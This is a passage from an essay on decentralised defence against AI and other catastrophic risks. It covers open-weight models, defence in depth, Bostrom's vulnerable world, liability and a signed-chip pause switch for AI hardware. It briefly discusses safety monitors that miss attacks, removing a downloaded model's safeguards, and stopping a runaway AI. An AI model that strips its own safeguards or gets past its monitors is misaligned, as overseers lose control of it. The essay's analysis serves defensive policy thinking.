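An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't switch off other people's copies or decide who may use them, so such models are an obvious counterweight to exclusive access. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin sympathizes with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that release them. Critics call some of these laboratories "distillation attackers" for training their models on the answers of American ones, but he has trouble taking the insult seriously.

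Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

If those estimates are right, a plotter who relied on public models would have only a short head start. But companies also have unreleased models, like the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December, which may give them a longer lead. Access to the same model doesn't give people equal power either, because a household might run one copy while a company with large datacenters runs a million.

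Open weights also help attackers. When someone uses a closed model to plan a crime, the company running it can notice and cut off their access. If they have downloaded the model, nobody can do that, and the developer can't recall the release if it turns out to be dangerous. They can often also train the model to ignore its safeguards.

The lag therefore also gives defenders time to prepare, but six months may be too short. Some organizations leave known flaws unpatched for more than a year, and Covid vaccines took most of a year to test and manufacture. A longer lag would help hospitals patch their software and scientists prepare for new pathogens, but it would also give the leading companies more power in the meantime.

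Buterin doesn't expect anyone to keep a dangerous ability to themselves for long. He writes that anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later. *Balance of Power* presents d/acc as the way to make a world with many powerful groups safe. This answers the objection only if the defenses arrive before the attackers' tools. Defenses against engineered pandemics aren't ready, so publishing a model that could design a pathogen would spread power but create a terrible risk.

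### Spreading power within constitutional limits

A society can also divide power among many groups while holding all of them to rules that none can change alone. James Madison defended the American constitution in 1788 on roughly these grounds. He wrote that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself.

For AI, this could mean giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access to the most capable models without releasing them to everyone. Lawyers for the president and for the opposition could then use equally good AI, and a poisoner would not have access to it. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI. One principle might require military AI to refuse unconstitutional orders no matter who gives them, which would restore some of the protection that the soldiers in Moscow provided.

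This approach limits two dangers, but Buterin has good reason to distrust such plans. It depends on institutions that a determined ruler could take over. Someone also has to decide who gets access, and a small group of approved companies and officials could start protecting one another.

Even so, Switzerland, his favorite example of decentralized government, has needed federal limits on its cantons. Swiss women gained the right to vote in national elections in 1971, but the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still excluded them from cantonal elections. Its male voters rejected women's suffrage again in April 1990. That November, the Federal Supreme Court ordered the canton to let women vote.

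## Prevention compared with resilience

Constitutional limits have to be in place before someone tries to seize power, because a successful coup is very hard to undo. Timing matters for other threats too, but the four domains sort threats only by where they strike (supplies, bodies, computers or beliefs), so a fire inspector, who prevents burns, would be in the same domain as a surgeon who treats them.

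The grid below adds a distinction between prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a harmful event from starting, response keeps it from growing, and resilience helps people live through it and recover. The entries come from Buterin's 2023 essay, except those in brackets, which are examples of what could fill the cells he left empty.

| | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
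| Physical resilience | (Arms control) | Missile shields | Satellite internet, local supplies, settlements on other planets |
| Biodefense | (DNA order screening, safer laboratories) | Early detection, tests, clean air, vaccines, masks | Research on treating Long Covid |
| Cyberdefense | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, login devices | Sandboxes that contain a break-in | Social recovery of lost keys |
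| Information defense | Blocking known scam sites | Community Notes, prediction markets | (Rerunning a manipulated election) |

The essay fills nine of the 12 cells. The gap in biodefense is the most surprising, because Buterin warns that laboratory leaks happen all the time and that anyone can design a genetic sequence, order it, and receive it within five days. None of the projects he lists would prevent a leak or stop such an order. He also looks forward to meat made without animals, which might reduce the risk of influenza from factory farms, but he mentions only the benefit to the animals.

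Even the tools in the first column only stop attacks from succeeding. A hardened phone keeps a hacker out, but he can still find better tools. In the essay, Buterin raises the idea of stopping a dangerous technology from existing at all only as a question. He asks whether the public might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, to rules that restrict it to a few developers.

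### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat prevention, response and resilience as layers that a threat has to get through one after another. The chance that it causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that people fail to prevent a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe, once started, becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

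Suppose people fail to prevent 10% of such threats, fail to contain 20% of the ones they don't prevent, and fail to survive 5% of the ones they don't contain. Each threat then has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Halving any of the three figures halves that chance to 0.05%.

Planners should therefore compare proportional improvements. Cutting the first figure by five percentage points halves the total risk. The same cut to the second figure reduces the risk by only a quarter, while the same cut to the third would eliminate it.

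A layer that almost always fails is usually a poor place to spend money. A large asteroid would damage the whole planet at once and leave little time to respond, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would rather pay for deflecting asteroids and securing food. When all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, the cheap improvements to any one eventually run out, and the next dollar does more good in another. A funder with a large enough budget should therefore support all three. This gives Buterin a reason to look at the empty cell in biodefense, where a first grant for DNA screening might achieve more than a tenth grant for vaccines. But other funders already support screening, so he would have to check what they have not funded.

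### When one cause defeats several layers

The calculation understates the risk if one event can make several layers fail. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a major war that ends cooperation on prevention, closes the vaccine laboratories and stops the food trade, so that all three layers fail. The total risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Halving the ordinary failure rate of any one layer then lowers the total only to 1.05%.

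The formula still holds, but the old figures no longer apply. About a third of the threats that get past the first two layers now come from the war, so the third layer fails 37% of the time instead of 5%. A planner who had tested the food stores only in peacetime would not know about the higher failure rate.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, but they give an example from aviation. In 1977, after a terrorist attack on another airport, many planes had to land at Tenerife. The airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway, and two planes collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history. They also advise against storing the plans for a power cut on a computer.

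AI may make shared failures more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 AI models and 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A company that uses one model to write its software and another to check it may have less protection than it thinks.

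*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends prioritizing safety techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often. Suppose a company's monitor misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second monitor that misses the same attacks wouldn't help, but adding one that misses 40% of attacks, independently of the first, would cut the share that gets past both to 4%.

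### Inventions that allow no second try

Buterin is optimistic partly because he sees a historical pattern in which one version of civilization's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, if people make the effort. His examples include smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. These problems developed slowly enough for people to notice them and invent remedies. Prevention matters most when the first failure could leave nobody alive to fix it.

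The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to consider a danger like this. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test proved them right. In 1954, other American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it had the force of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

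He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of the punishment. At today's population, that is over 8,000 people. Stored food might help a country through the first few explosions, but more would follow.

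Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis assumes that governments can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, that they can't reliably solve serious problems together, and that people's motives vary widely.

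Bostrom doesn't think differential technology development, his own idea, is enough here. Delaying a dangerous invention can give people more time, but it can't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once every protective technology has been developed. He concludes that only very effective policing and strong global governance could protect against black balls in general. The "freedom tag" that Buterin uses as a warning comes from this paper, where Bostrom imagines officers watching the tag's video whenever software flags suspicious activity. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system because, he explains, people already know them well. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

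In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that people reason badly about policy when they focus on unlikely, extreme cases. This is a good argument against building the surveillance system now. It is less reassuring about future inventions, since data on bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted the destruction of Hiroshima.

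Some smaller harms are irreversible too. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a break-in, but it can't make its patients' records private again once the thieves have published them.

### What people can do without a treaty

A town can store food or buy batteries without any other country's agreement. It also doesn't have to guess what will go wrong, because the same supplies would help after a volcanic eruption, a war or a power grid failure. But prevention requires someone to recognize the danger first, and builders used asbestos widely before they learned that it made people ill.

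*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that preventing dangerous uses of AI also gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later. A government might be able to supervise a dozen large companies, but supervising every small business that can spend $100,000 would be impractical and intrusive.

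Buterin gives an example of how quickly a rule can become outdated. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB-1047, a bill covering new AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an excellent model that had cost only $6 million to train.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to spend more effort on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which systems exist or who has them. They compare it to building flood defenses as well as cutting emissions. Using the example of a criminal who sends employees convincing fake emails, they divide adaptation into three steps:

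- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the police can threaten punishment, so deterrence belongs here.
- **Defense** makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff and limit who can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief doesn't know which ones to believe.

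Their examples also help fill the information defense cell that Buterin left empty. A government can rerun an election if there is strong evidence of manipulation, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after disputed votes. That would give voters another chance, although a fake video might still influence them the second time.

Adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger, and they worry that AI could do permanent damage before society adapts. They therefore recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, which means that adaptation partly depends on developers holding back.

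There is also little evidence yet about which measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Researchers are still working out what to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between preserving a system and changing it. For example, a town that rebuilds every house on the same floodplain has recovered, but it is still exposed to floods.

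Prevention and resilience can also conflict. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone else, so that other people can't own the machines that make it. Buterin wants hospitals to make their own vaccines. If they need a DNA-writing machine for that, a dishonest employee could use it to make something dangerous. Machines that check each sequence before writing it might satisfy both, but someone would have to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date and stop owners from disabling the check.

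### Liability for hijacked equipment

Buterin added prevention to d/acc in his 2025 essay, in response to people worried about AI safety. They told him his defenses would be fine if the world had 50 years, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay and admitted that that essay had offered little more than "vague appeals" against building risky kinds of superintelligence.

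He first proposes legal liability, which would let people sue over damage an AI causes. He would prefer to start by holding users liable, because they decide what the AI does and liability would give them a reason to choose tools that follow instructions closely. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable would also put pressure on people who may never have chosen to use AI.

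Liability does well on d/acc's two tests, because it rewards people for improving their defenses and doesn't require a central authority to decide in advance what they may build. But it is weakest for the largest disasters, because people can't lose more than they have. Suppose a datacenter owner has $10 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI will use her machines to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but her own expected loss is only $10,000, so she has little financial reason to spend more than that on security. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer with more money at stake could insist on better security.

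The rule might also concentrate power indirectly. A small clinic that feared a lawsuit could move all its computing to one of the largest cloud companies, which can afford good security and lawyers. Buterin warns of a related danger in putting liability everywhere, because small innovators need to work without fear of lawsuits. He also accepts that liability would not restrain militaries.

### A pause button for AI hardware

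If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years. He thinks one year of emergency effort could be worth 100 years of complacent work. The same cut might also make the difference in whether people could stop a runaway AI in a fast-moving conflict.

In the most detailed version, manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, including at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's datacenters running while shutting down another's. Ordinary laptops would not need the chip, which is why he aims for a 90% to 99% cut in computing power instead of a complete shutdown.

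In March 2026, Buterin repeated the idea when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI datacenters. Buterin thought that being able to reduce computing power by 90% to 99% would be better than a complete halt (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

The switch is hard to reconcile with d/acc's second test, because three organisations would gain power over nearly all advanced AI. Under Buterin's design, they could only stop everyone at once, so a country that used its control of one organisation to stop others would also shut down its own machines. That is much better than letting one government continue while others wait.

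Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop the AI, but it also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each body independently has a 1% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, for example because of hacking or political pressure, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 3% per year. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to about 0.03%, but then two bodies would have to agree to stop a dangerous AI.

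On the first test, the switch is a defense against a runaway AI but could weaken other defenses. It would stop datacenters that might be dangerous, but also those used to look for software flaws and help design vaccines. An attacker who already had what he needed could strike during the pause. The switch also wouldn't affect hardware made before the rule, so a military might keep a secret stock of old chips.

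Buterin describes both liability and the switch as temporary, because he expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers. The delay these measures provide helps only if people use it to build defenses that will still work afterward.

### Two records of restraint

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is the best precedent for prevention that doesn't need a powerful central authority. It phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Nielsen cites CFCs and asbestos as evidence that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. Each country passed and enforced its own rules, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They had detected the cheating by measuring the air far from the source, without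 searching any factories. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

Circumstances were unusually favorable for phasing out CFCs. A small number of companies made most of them and could sell substitutes, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. The damage was also visible before it became catastrophic. A company has much less reason to give up advanced AI if no substitute would earn as much.

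Nuclear non-proliferation is closer to what an AI agreement would require, because nuclear technology gives countries military power. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2019, Bostrom counted nine and gave treaties part of the credit. South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them. But restraint was easier because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

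The non-proliferation treaty also does worse than the Montreal Protocol on d/acc's second test. It recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and is meant to keep all others from having nuclear weapons. Enforcement has sometimes been violent, as when Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981. Buterin accepts that non-proliferation has succeeded "so far" but says that strategies of slowing technology down can't work forever.

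Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a slowdown could still work for long enough. In their 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work to make it safe and spread its power widely. Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

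Inspectors would at first have one of the advantages they have with nuclear weapons, because the most advanced AI needs datacenters too large to hide easily. If Buterin is right about laptops, inspectors would lose that advantage about five years after each new ability appeared. An agreement that lasted until 2040 would therefore have to keep extending its limits to smaller computers, or slow improvements in computers.
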